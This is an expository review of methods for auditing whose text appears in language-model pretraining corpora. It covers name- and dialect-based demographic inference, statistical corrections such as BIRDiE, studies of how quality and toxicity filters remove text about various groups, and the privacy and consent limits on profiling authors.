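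The team found a similar pattern with gender in 10,000 Chinese names written in Latin letters. Haiku labelled only 8.2% of them and matched the name's majority gender for 85.1% of those, while genderize.io labelled 79.3% and matched 70.4% of those. On the 735 names that both labelled, they were equally accurate. But Gemini, Google's model, was about 7 percentage points more accurate than genderize.io on the names that both of them labelled.

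Language models were more useful on a list of 300 political scientists from many countries, whom a research assistant had classified from public profiles. All the gender tools agreed with the assistant on at least 97% of the people they labelled. For race, Haiku and Gemini agreed with the assistant on about 89%. One neural network that had correctly classified 74% of the North Carolina voters agreed with the assistant on only 56% of the scholars, presumably because it was trained on American names. But the team had deliberately included many hard cases in the list. After they reweighted it to resemble political scientists in general, Haiku and surname-only WRU each labelled around two thirds of the scholars and agreed with the assistant on about 94% of those they labelled.

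Traditional tools produce the same problem when researchers set them to return only confident guesses, as they commonly do. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* compared three gender tools on an international dataset and found that a confidence threshold reduced errors among the labelled names but excluded so many people, especially from Asian countries, that the overall error rate rose.

### From labels to group differences

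An auditor of training text will often want to measure a difference between groups, such as whether a filter removes more pages by Black authors than by White ones. Pipal and colleagues studied a case where the true difference was known, using voters' party registration. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Like most applied studies, they first treated each tool's best guess as a fact, which they call a hard label. With this method, every tool understated the gap, by between 36% and 65% of its size.

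Weighting, the usual way to use probabilities instead of labels, counts a voter with a 62% probability of being Black as 0.62 of a Black voter and 0.38 of a White one. In the North Carolina sample, it did even worse than labels, understating the gap by 58% to 81%.

An invented example illustrates both failures. In one county, 20% of White voters and 70% of Black voters are Democrats, a gap of 50 points. Two surnames have 100 voters each. The first has 80 White and 20 Black voters, so 30 are Democrats (16 White and 14 Black). The second has 20 White and 80 Black voters, so 60 are Democrats (4 White and 56 Black). The analyst knows everyone's surname and party and the racial makeup of each surname, but not any individual's race.

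With hard labels, the analyst labels everyone with the first surname White and everyone with the second Black, and finds a gap of 60 − 30 = 30 points. Each labelled group contains 20 people of the other race, which brings the two averages closer together. Weighting treats each surname's rate, 30% or 60%, as if it were the same for both races. The estimate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36% for White voters and 54% for Black voters, so the gap shrinks to 18 points.

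McCartan and colleagues built an estimator called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which assumes that people of the same race from the same area are equally likely to be Democrats whatever their surname. A White Smith, for example, is as likely to be a Democrat as a White Thomas from the same area. This is much easier to believe than the assumption weighting needs, which is that a White Smith and a Black Smith from the same area are equally likely to be Democrats. That is plainly false. If BIRDiE's assumption holds, only race can explain why one surname in the example has a higher share of Democrats than the other. The share is 30 points higher for the surname that is 80% Black than for the one that is 20% Black, so going from 0% to 100% Black must add 50 points, which is the true gap.

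In statistical terms, the surname is an instrument, meaning it is related to race but affects the outcome only through race. Real data have thousands of surnames, and each gives another equation for the same few unknown rates. BIRDiE fits all these equations together, keeps every estimated rate between 0% and 100%, and uses each person's party to update the estimate of that person's race.

Changing the assumption brought the estimate much closer to the true gap in the team's own test on North Carolina's register. The true gap was 54.6 points. The most popular existing method estimated 24.1, and BIRDiE estimated 48.5 using the same BISG probabilities. In the later test by Pipal and colleagues, three versions of BIRDiE came within 1.2 to 2.9 points of the true gap. But when the team fitted separate rates for each county and used only surnames to predict race, BIRDiE understated the gap by 9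 to 12 points.

BIRDiE fails where a surname affects the outcome directly, as when an employer discriminates against certain names or a campaign chooses which voters to contact by surname. It also does little to improve estimates of group totals. Its surname-only version put the Black share of the sample at about 15%, when the true share was 25%. Adding up pyethnicity's probabilities gave a total within 0.3 points of the truth, but the same probabilities understated the party gap by more than half. A method that estimates totals accurately may therefore still be badly wrong about differences between groups.

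Hard labels can also exaggerate a difference. The White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than the Black voters, but Haiku's labels gave a difference of about 10 years. Haiku had answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young. Replacing the "Unknown" answers with pyethnicity's guesses made the age difference almost exactly right, but the combined labels still showed only half of the gap in party registration.

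### Clues in the writing itself

When a text has no author name, researchers have only the writing itself to go on. The dialect classifier that auditors applied to C4 comes from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They considered using names, but social media services give little information about authors, and many of the names were obviously not real.

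The researchers matched the locations of tweets to census areas of typically 600 to 3,000 people. Their program learned four sets of word probabilities, one each for African American, Hispanic, Asian and White populations. They assumed that an author's mix of the four would resemble the mix of people in the neighbourhood, but allowed individual messages to differ. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low African American score if its words are more typical of other places.

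The classifier picked up real features of the dialect. Of 31 spellings that linguists associate with African American pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in its African American vocabulary as in the others. "Iont", for "I don't", was about 930 times as common. The "Asian" vocabulary failed, collecting mostly words from foreign languages. Even where the classifier works, its score measures only how closely a text's vocabulary resembles tweets from certain neighbourhoods. Blodgett and colleagues note that some speakers of the dialect are not African American.

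The classifier works less well on web pages. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American Language, all trained in linguistics, read 1,054 C4 pages that the classifier had flagged. The readers found features of the variety in 44.7% of pages that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it gave more than 0.9. Keeping only the high-scoring pages to reduce errors would therefore have increased the share of wrongly flagged pages. Many of the pages were lists of search terms and the names of rap artists. The classifier considers which words occur but not their order, so it can't distinguish such a list from speech.

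Language models can infer personal traits from subtle clues. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on the comments of 520 Reddit users, asking for traits such as location, age and income. GPT-4 read a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" and correctly inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. But the researchers chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and they determined the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves. The 85% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers on text rich in clues, and an ordinary web page offers far fewer.

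Results for race are discouraging. In a test reported in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed the race of social media authors from their posts. It was right for 79% of the posts it answered, which is no better than guessing White every time, because 79% of the authors were White. It correctly identified 96% of the White authors as White but did no better than chance on everyone else.

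Models can also mistake a formal style for a sign that the writer is older. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right. Three other models did no better than chance (33%), though they reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. They usually attributed the 17-year-old's formal answer to an adult. The study used only those three texts, which ran against age stereotypes, so its percentages don't estimate how often models make this mistake in general.

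### Measuring a rare group

Even a very accurate classifier can badly miscount a rare group, as with the Fijian pages. Two numbers describe its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of the group's documents that it flags, and specificity, the share of other documents that it leaves unflagged.

If a group wrote 1,000 documents in a corpus of a million, or 0.1%, a classifier with 80% sensitivity would flag 800 of them. With 99.9% specificity, it would also wrongly flag 999 of the other 999,000 documents. The 1,799 flagged documents would make up about 0.18% of the corpus, nearly twice the group's true share, and 55.5% of them would be false positives.

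If the error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.001799 − 0.001) / 0.799 = 0.001, or 0.1%, as it should be. The difficulty lies in knowing the specificity precisely enough. If the researchers wrongly believed it to be 99.95%, the formula would give (0.001799 − 0.0005) / 0.7995, or 0.16%, which is 62% too high. Small errors in the other direction are just as damaging:

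| Specificity the researchers assume | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.16% |
| 99.90% (the true value) | 0.10% |
| 99.85% | 0.04% |
| 99.80% | below zero |

A mistake about sensitivity does much less harm. Assuming 70% instead of 80% would move the corrected share only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

Few validation studies could distinguish a specificity of 99.9% from one of 99.95%. If the true specificity were 99.9%, researchers who tested the classifier on 10,000 documents known to come from outside the group would expect ten false positives. By chance, they would see five or fewer about one time in fifteen, and five would lead them to estimate 99.95%. The specificity may also differ between the validation text and the corpus, as the lists of rap artists showed.

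It is often more practical to have people read a sample of the flagged documents, and a few hundred are enough for a usable estimate. In the example, they would find that about 44.5% were genuine. Multiplying the flagged share by that figure and dividing by the sensitivity (0.18% × 0.445 / 0.8) gives the true share of 0.1%, and the specificity isn't needed. The readers' judgments in C4 are a check of this kind. Weighted by the number of pages at each score, they imply that about 42% of the pages scoring above 0.5 had features of African American Language. Sensitivity is still hard to measure, because that requires finding the group's documents among the hundreds of millions that the classifier didn't flag. A later section covers researchers' counts of the variety across corpora.

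### Uses that hold up and uses that don't

Estimates of group totals are defensible when researchers have measured the tool's error rates for each group, on the same kind of text or people, and have accounted for the cases the tool left unclassified. Lockhart and colleagues recommend using names only for such aggregates, and checking them against a survey of part of the population. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* comes close to this. It infers gender and origin from authors' names to publish totals for whole research communities, and states that the results do not recover anyone's own gender identity, ethnicity or nationality. Estimating differences between groups requires more care than estimating totals, because the estimator must also have passed a test on known differences.

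Names are also suitable evidence when the question is how others perceive a name. In the job-application test described earlier, for example, the applicants are fictional, so only the associations their names carry matter.

Inferred labels on single documents are not defensible. Most of the labels for a rare group may be wrong, and errors are most common for the groups that auditors usually want to find. A developer who repeated every page that the dialect classifier flagged, hoping to give African American Language more weight in training, would mostly add weight to other kinds of text. Attaching a guessed race or gender to an identifiable writer also raises questions of privacy and consent, which a later section covers.

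Names are available for only part of the text. Shops, companies and government offices rarely name the people who write their pages, and forum users mostly go by handles. The main exception is academic papers, which were the second-largest part of Olmo 3's training mix. They nearly always name their authors, and tools that infer gender from names do well on Western academic names. It should therefore be possible to estimate the share of women among their authors. That estimate could not be extended to the rest of the corpus, because people who write academic papers are a poor sample of people who write web pages.

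## Whose text the data filters remove

A researcher can test whether a filter removes more of one group's text than another's by collecting pages that come with some information about their writers or subjects, running a real filter over them and comparing the removal rates. This doesn't require knowing who wrote the whole corpus.

### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built a copy of GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. The filter is a classifier that estimates the probability that a page belongs with a set of examples of good text, which came from Wikipedia, books, and pages linked in popular Reddit posts.

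The team ran its copy of the filter on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They had no data on individual students, but they matched each school's location to census figures. Articles from large schools and from schools in urban, educated or expensive areas got higher scores on average.

The effects were modest. A regression on 968 schools estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Moving from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one added 6.9 percentage points to the score, and doubling local home values added 1 point. All the features together explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

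Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Words like "I" and "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The London press officer's long, impersonal, political article on export quotas would probably score higher than a coffee farmer's short account of her own harvest.

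The scores also had little to do with quality as people usually judge it. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the question the student answered predicted the score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

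School newspapers are a narrow kind of text. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used a much broader source, the pages where site owners describe themselves. They searched 24 Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2023 for addresses containing words like "about" or "bio", and found such pages on 10.3 million sites. They labeled each site using its "about" page, and ran the filters on another page drawn at random from the same site.

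A web address containing "about-me" or "bio" marked a site as an individual's, and one containing "about-us" marked it as an organisation's. Where the address just had "about", a classifier labelled the site using the pronouns and personal names on the page. It scored 89 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels. About 2.6 million sites belonged to individuals.

To find occupations and other social roles, the team labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a small language model to recognise statements such as "I'm a nurse and a mother". The model scored 90 on the same scale and found at least one role on 77.7% of individuals' pages. The team did not try to label race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages.

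The team used geoparsing software to label each site with the country its "about" page mentioned most. This labelled 63.2% of sites, compared with about 10% for country-code domain endings. In a check of 200 pages, 91% of the labels correctly identified the most-mentioned country, but only 79.5% of sites came from or were based in the labelled country, so perhaps a fifth of the labels are wrong about where a site's owners are. Such errors usually blur differences between groups, so the true regional gaps may be somewhat larger than the measured ones.

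All ten filters came from real pipelines. Five score how closely a page resembles a reference collection, and four identify English. The tenth is a set of hand-written rules from Gopher, a DeepMind language model, which drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or lacking in common words like "the" and "of". Since developers choose different cut-offs, the team tried a strict one that keeps the top-scoring 10% of pages and a lenient one that removes the bottom 10%. If the resemblance filters treated all occupations alike, every figure in this table would be 10%.

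| Reference collection | Role with most pages kept (strict cut-off) | Role with most pages removed (lenient cut-off) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Reddit-linked pages (as for the Pile) | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites (as for Meta's first Llama) | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
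| Wikipedia, using a classifier | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Wikipedia, using a small language model | Law clerk, 30% | Jewellery designer, 17% |

These filters largely sort pages by subject. Pages about news, film and research tended to score high, while those about home improvement, cleaning and property tended to score low. In a regression, many subjects had a stronger effect on the score than the site's region or whether it belonged to an individual. For low-scoring occupations such as home inspector, using more of the trade's vocabulary didn't raise the score and sometimes lowered it.

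Pages by people in less prestigious jobs also scored slightly lower with all five resemblance filters. A link with pay appeared only for the small language model trained on Wikipedia and for Gopher's rules.

A filter built on another developer's idea of quality can favor different topics. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compared a Romanian quality classifier with an English one. Food and dining made up a similar share of the unfiltered pages in both languages, but the Romanian classifier increased that share and the English one reduced it.

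*AboutMe* found that two filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. With the strict cut-off, the copy of GPT-3's filter kept only 8% of organisations' pages and 15% of individuals'. The team had expected organisations to do better because they can pay for professional writing and editing. Part of the reason they did worse is that many run online shops, whose pages are mostly product lists. But individuals also scored higher than organisations on the same subject with nearly every filter, and organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. A good deal of what these filters remove is commercial text, which weakens the complaint that they mainly remove ordinary people's writing.

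Region mattered most for the filters that identify English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject explains part of this gap, since 29.2% of East Asian sites fell into a low-scoring group about equipment and production. But all four English filters still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the team adjusted for subject and length.

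Lucy and colleagues read some of the paragraphs that the filters had labelled as not English. Some were in another language, such as a Chinese translation beside the English original. Others were in English but full of local names for people, places and products. The filters probably mislabel more English text than the study found, because the team had already dropped every page that scored 0.5 or lower on one of the four English filters.

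The filters did not clearly favour richer countries. Three of them showed weak correlations between a country's gross domestic product (GDP) and its average score, but these were no longer significant when the team left out China, which has a huge economy and low scores. Because the study used total GDP, which depends heavily on population, it does not rule out a link with income per person.

### African American Language

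*AboutMe* groups pages by region and occupation, so it can't show how filtering affects a variety of English shared by many people in one country. Deas and colleagues looked for African American Language in twelve corpora, using the dialect classifier that is often wrong on web pages. It flagged 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and 0.12% in Dolma. It flagged 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009%, the lowest share of the twelve, in FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps only pages a classifier rates as educational. The educational classifier therefore seems to have cut the share about thirtyfold.

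The team then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on text from RedPajama-v2. They compared pages that the dialect classifier had scored as at least 80% likely to be African American Language with pages it had scored as at least 80% likely to be White mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave higher scores to White mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text.

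This result is weaker than it looks, because most C4 pages with such high dialect scores did not contain the dialect. If the same is true of RedPajama-v2, some of the filters were giving low scores to junk, such as lists of search terms. The mainstream pages were also about 50% longer on average, and many quality filters give longer pages higher scores.

A second test avoided the classifier's worst errors by using hip-hop lyrics, tweets and transcripts of conversations with African Americans. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than the lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are rare on the web. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect how well the variety is represented in a corpus more than the filters do.

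Native speakers also read texts from C4 that had features of the variety, to test how well the corpus represents people who speak this way. They judged 51% of these texts unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of those, 70% did not seem to be by a human at all. The rest included corporate marketing and forum posts with exaggerated slang. Some text was in a similar variety, such as Hawaiian Creole. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 shared passages of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics.

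Only about 42% of flagged C4 pages had features of the variety, as the previous section explained. If about half of those read like a native speaker's writing, only about one flagged page in five is the kind of text the auditors were looking for.

The readers also rated 28.9% of the texts in C4 as inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. These two figures deserve little weight because the readers hardly agreed on what was inappropriate and agreed on stereotypes no more than they would by chance. They agreed much better on whether a native speaker had written a text.

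Adding more text that resembles African American Language to a corpus could make its representation of the variety worse. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 such pages, and native speakers wrote 200 of them. If a developer loosens a filter and lets in another 1,000, of which native speakers wrote 100, the share written by native speakers drops from 20% to 15%. The model would learn the variety mostly from advertisements, parodies and other imitations, along with the subjects and attitudes that come with them.

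If a variety made up more of the training text, models might write in it more, which some of its speakers may not want. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A model that understands a variety can still be useful to speakers who don't want it to write that way. The team also warns that collecting more of a community's text without its consent creates privacy risks, and recommends involving speakers in choosing sources, particularly for medical and legal uses.

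### Text about women, transgender people and Central Americans

Developers also use filters to remove obscene or hateful text, but these can remove inoffensive text about the people such language often targets. Studies of this problem measure which people a text mentions, not who wrote it.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, identified the people named in five samples of about 103,000 English web pages and looked up their gender and origin in a public database. The blocklist that Google used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among Western women, the harm filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors. Two quality filters removed mentions of Western men more often than mentions of Western women, by a much larger margin. The one trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 44.6% of mentions of Western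 men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women.

In the study's counts, women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the blocklist and 24.7% after the Reddit-based quality filter. The blocklist was biased against mentions of women, but it barely changed their share of mentions. Everyone in the study was notable enough to have a Wikipedia page, so the balance may be different for other people.

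In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended the test to general mentions of gender and origin. They ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The table gives the percentage of sentences that some of these systems flagged.

| Group in the sentence | C4 blocklist | Dolma toxicity classifier | Llama Guard (Meta) | Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) |
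|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 56.5% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 98.7% |

According to the paper, these rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four pretraining filters had already flagged, so they are not removal rates for the web as a whole. That description is uncertain, because the four filters' rates for cisgender people add up to only 77%, and they should add up to at least 100% if every sentence had a flag.

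Looking only at flagged sentences can make a blocklist seem to affect two groups differently when it removes the same share of both. Suppose a blocklist flags 20 of every 1,000 mentions of each group, while the other filters flag another 20 mentions of the first group but only 6 of the second. The blocklist then accounts for 20 of 40 flagged mentions of the first group (50%) and 20 of 26 of the second (77%). The table's gap for transgender people is about this size. There may still be a real difference, since the 2021 audit of C4 found that the same blocklist removed many inoffensive pages about gay people and lesbians, but the table can't show how large that difference is.

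The pretraining filters also differed from one another. Dolma's classifier and a list of slurs both flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

The figure for Central Americans needs checking. Three systems flagged nearly every sentence, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. A few advertisements repeated many times in the sample would produce this pattern, and Stranisci and colleagues don't report removing duplicates. There were only 9,975 sentences for all regions combined. If most of the Central American ones are copies of a few passages, the figure is weak evidence of how filters treat text about the region.

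Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence Dolma's classifier flagged described how to examine a wart. The students most often gave practical information as a reason to keep a sentence, followed by political viewpoints.

The 88.5% is not an error rate for ordinary web text, because the team chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. Two students are also too few to represent readers in general, and they disagreed with each other on about 15% of the sentences. Their reasons also conflicted, since they wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work as degrading but keep others because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

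### The case for filtering

Much of the raw web is boilerplate, spam, pornography and lists of products, and a model gains little from most of it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale, and that a tiny set of excellent pages lacks diversity. This supports filtering with lenient cut-offs, which reduce the effect of a filter's preferences on whose text remains.

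Filtering also saves computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the tokens. Small models did better with filtered text, but large models that trained for long enough did best with no filter.

The team estimates that the same could hold for a pool of 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ computing operations, far more than current training runs use. Developers therefore still have a practical reason to filter, but the discarded text evidently contains something that a large enough model can use.

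Safety is another reason to filter text, but it applies only to filters that look for harmful text. In tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the Reddit-based quality filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged. Relying on it to clean up the corpus would therefore have raised the share of flagged sentences.

Some people would also rather be left out, and Lucy and colleagues point out that writers may object to the use of their work on grounds of copyright or consent. A high removal rate hurts a group that wants models to learn its language and concerns, but illustrators who don't want a company to train on their websites may welcome it.

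*Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) proposes choosing pages by cultural scope as well as by the usual measures of quality. Developers could then decide explicitly how much culturally specific text to keep. In most pipelines, that amount is now a side effect of other filters.

### What filtering does to a model

None of the audits in this section trained a model on the text the filters kept. Stranisci and Hardmeier list this as future work. Mohri and colleagues trained models on differently filtered text, but they measured how well the models predicted other text and answered standard benchmark questions, not the opinions the models expressed.

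The closest evidence comes from work on toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) trained models on several filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. Removing toxic pages made a model less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. Quality filtering made a model more likely to write toxic text, which fits the later finding that quality filters let much of it through.

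*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing pages above various toxicity scores. With the strictest cut-off, the model's prediction error on the most toxic pages rose from 2.62 to 3.52. On Wikipedia articles it rose from 2.87 to 3.14, so the filter also made the model somewhat worse at predicting harmless text.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) examined models that researchers had altered to make them less toxic. The models became worse at predicting text in general, and especially at predicting African American English and text containing words like "gay" or "Muslim". This is probably because such text is often wrongly labeled as toxic in the examples used to teach toxicity detection.

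These experiments show that filtering changes what a model writes and which language it handles well, but not whether it changes the views the model expresses on topics such as immigration or the role of women. A direct test would train two models on the same crawl with different filters and give both the same opinion survey. The difference might be small, since *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), which a later section covers, suggests that differences in data curation may have little effect on a corpus's overall political makeup.

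## Ethical and legal limits on profiling authors

Auditors can show that a filter removes more of one group's text than another's only if they first decide which texts belong to which group, and the writers rarely agreed to be classified. The London press officer published an article about coffee growers that didn't state the writer's race, gender or age. An auditor who labels the writer a white woman in her thirties adds all three, and may get some of them wrong. But if auditors refuse to label anyone, they can't show whether a group is missing from the training text.

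### Categories that people did not choose

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, review how computational linguists use personal names and object to most of these uses. They criticise tools that allow only two genders and studies that apply American racial categories in countries where people don't use them. Names can also mislead because colonial governments forced Indigenous people to take Western names, and many Chinese people adopt one for work. The paper adopts a 1980s study's rule that a name is evidence about the people who gave it, not the person who bears it.

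Incorrect labels can stay in use after the study that produced them is over. In 2012 two researchers published gender labels for named computational linguistics authors, and other researchers kept using the list. According to Gautam and colleagues, the list misgenders some scientists and includes others under names they no longer use, and some of those affected have spoken publicly about the harm.

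The paper accepts studies of what a model associates with a name, and considers studies that use the names of imaginary people barely acceptable. It rejects any finding about real people that rests on names alone. This standard would rule out most name-based estimates of who wrote a corpus, even when the researchers publish only totals.

One could reply that a study of how other people see someone, such as the job-application test, should measure the imposed category. Gautam and colleagues agree that researchers may study perceptions.

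Claims about who wrote a corpus are usually about identity, so this reply doesn't help much with them. A better defence of reporting totals is that they attach no public label to anyone. Lockhart and colleagues would allow researchers to estimate totals from names if they check the results against a survey, which seems more reasonable than a complete ban. Gautam and colleagues point out that nobody can know how wrong the labels are without asking some of the people labelled, and this applies to totals as much as to individual labels.

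### Inference as a privacy harm

Staab and colleagues showed by 2023 that a language model could guess personal traits from Reddit comments about as well as a careful human reader. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, May 2026) compared a model's guesses with what people had reported about themselves. The researchers paid 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories and fill in a survey. They removed every message in which a classifier found an explicit statement about the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to infer three traits from the remaining messages.

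| Trait | Model's score (F1, out of 100) | Score for always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 86 | 26 |
| Gender | 76 | 52 |
| Age bracket | 51 | 23 |

The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the useful evidence for country and gender. The country score is probably the least surprising of the three, because many of the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese and the classifier didn't check for locations, so mentions of a city or currency could remain in the text.

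The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. It labelled 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men, placed only 53% of the Pakistanis in Pakistan, and put all 59 users aged 45 or over in the wrong age bracket. Zaman and Garimella conclude that inference harms people by exposing those who fit the model's assumptions and misrepresenting those who don't.

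Women made up 34% of the donors, but the published error rates imply that this model labelled only about 22% of them as women. If it made similar errors on web pages, an auditor who used it to count authors would find a shortage of women even in a corpus with no shortage.

The team also tested whether the model could infer more sensitive traits for 212 of the Indian donors. Its score for religion was 71 from chat histories and 83 from YouTube searches. The first figure may mean very little, because calling everyone Hindu would also score 71 in a group that is 80% Hindu, roughly India's national share. The team also collected the donors' caste but did not try to infer it, because it feared legitimising automated caste profiling. It did infer religion and voting preference, which can also be dangerous to reveal, so where to draw the line is evidently a matter of judgement.

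The chat-log donors had each written around a thousand messages on average, which is far more evidence than a typical web page contains. They also wrote those messages in private, whereas people who write web pages choose to publish them.

Auditors can fairly defend reading a page by pointing out that its author published it. That defense is weaker for labeling the author with a guessed trait, because a person who publishes a recipe hasn't disclosed their religion. Auditors can't prevent such guesses by holding back, since anyone with a language model can now make them. But an auditor who releases millions of web addresses with a guessed religion beside each saves a hostile government or a stalker most of the work.

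### Text whose owners want it left out

Website operators can ask crawlers to stay away. The fullest account of a developer acting on such requests is the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, a model with openly available training data. The team listed sites that were blocking at least one of the common AI crawlers in January 2025, then removed those sites' text from every crawl in its datasets, back to 2013. This included text collected before the sites began blocking crawlers.

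Retroactive removal matters because blocking a crawler today doesn't remove copies that an archive made earlier. The largest American developers are less specific. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers only how the company's own crawler behaves, which respects robots.txt "where appropriate". According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company also applies opt-outs to public web datasets where the signals are available, but the summary doesn't explain how far back this goes.

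Even the Apertus method can miss sites that opt out later. The team reused its January 2025 list of sites that block AI crawlers for a model whose data runs to April 2026, so the corpus may still include older pages from a site that first blocked those crawlers in mid-2025.

Opt-outs can also make a group look neglected. Suppose two groups each wrote 1,000 of the pages in a crawl, and site owners withdraw 300 of the first group's pages and 100 of the second's. The first group's share falls from 50% to about 44%. An auditor who sees only the finished corpus would probably report this as under-representation, and a developer who responded by repeating the remaining pages would give extra weight to a group that had asked for less. An audit should therefore calculate representation ratios before and after opt-outs, which is possible only if the developer records what it removed and why.

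Robots.txt is a crude form of consent, because a forum's owner decides for all its members and the coffee growers whom the press officer interviewed have no say.

### What the safeguards cost

An auditor can avoid guessing by using only what people state about themselves. Lucy and colleagues did this with "about" pages, which meant leaving out race and gender. People rarely state such traits in chats either. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, but only about one message in 1,100 disclosed the user's gender and one in 200 the user's age. People who do mention such traits are unlikely to be typical. A Catholic who writes "as a Catholic" probably writes about religion more than most Catholics, so a corpus study that relied on such phrases would misjudge both the group's size and its views.

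Voluntary samples give better labels because people supply their own, but those labels are accurate only about the people who volunteer. Two-thirds of the paid chat donors were men, and fewer than 6% were 45 or over. Most of the scholars whom Lockhart and colleagues emailed didn't take part, and nobody could send a questionnaire to the anonymous writers of most web text. Asking people directly doesn't fully solve the problem of imposed categories either, since the chat study recorded gender only as male or female.

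Publishing totals and discarding the individual labels prevents the harm done by the 2012 list, but other researchers then can't check the labels or reuse them to study something else. Totals can also expose people when a group is tiny, because a corpus may contain only one person who writes about politics in a small language. Statistical offices withhold small counts for this reason, but doing so here would hide the groups that auditors worry about most.

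Researchers who have self-reported data can easily publish error rates by group. These rates would have shown users of the chat model that it failed on half of the women despite its respectable score of 76 for gender. But the rates are unreliable when groups are small. If a tool is wrong about 10 of 20 people, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The rates also don't transfer well between populations. Gautam and colleagues note that rates measured on people who write social science papers in English would be of little use for a system whose users are mostly in India.

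Community members can sometimes tell an auditor things that no classifier could. For example, native speakers of African American Language recognised parodies and marketing in C4. Members can also object to the categories, or to the study itself, before it begins. Gautam and colleagues recommend involving them and remind researchers that they may decide not to do the study. Participation takes time and limits scale, because a panel that can read a thousand pages can't read a billion. The few members invited also can't consent for the rest of the group.

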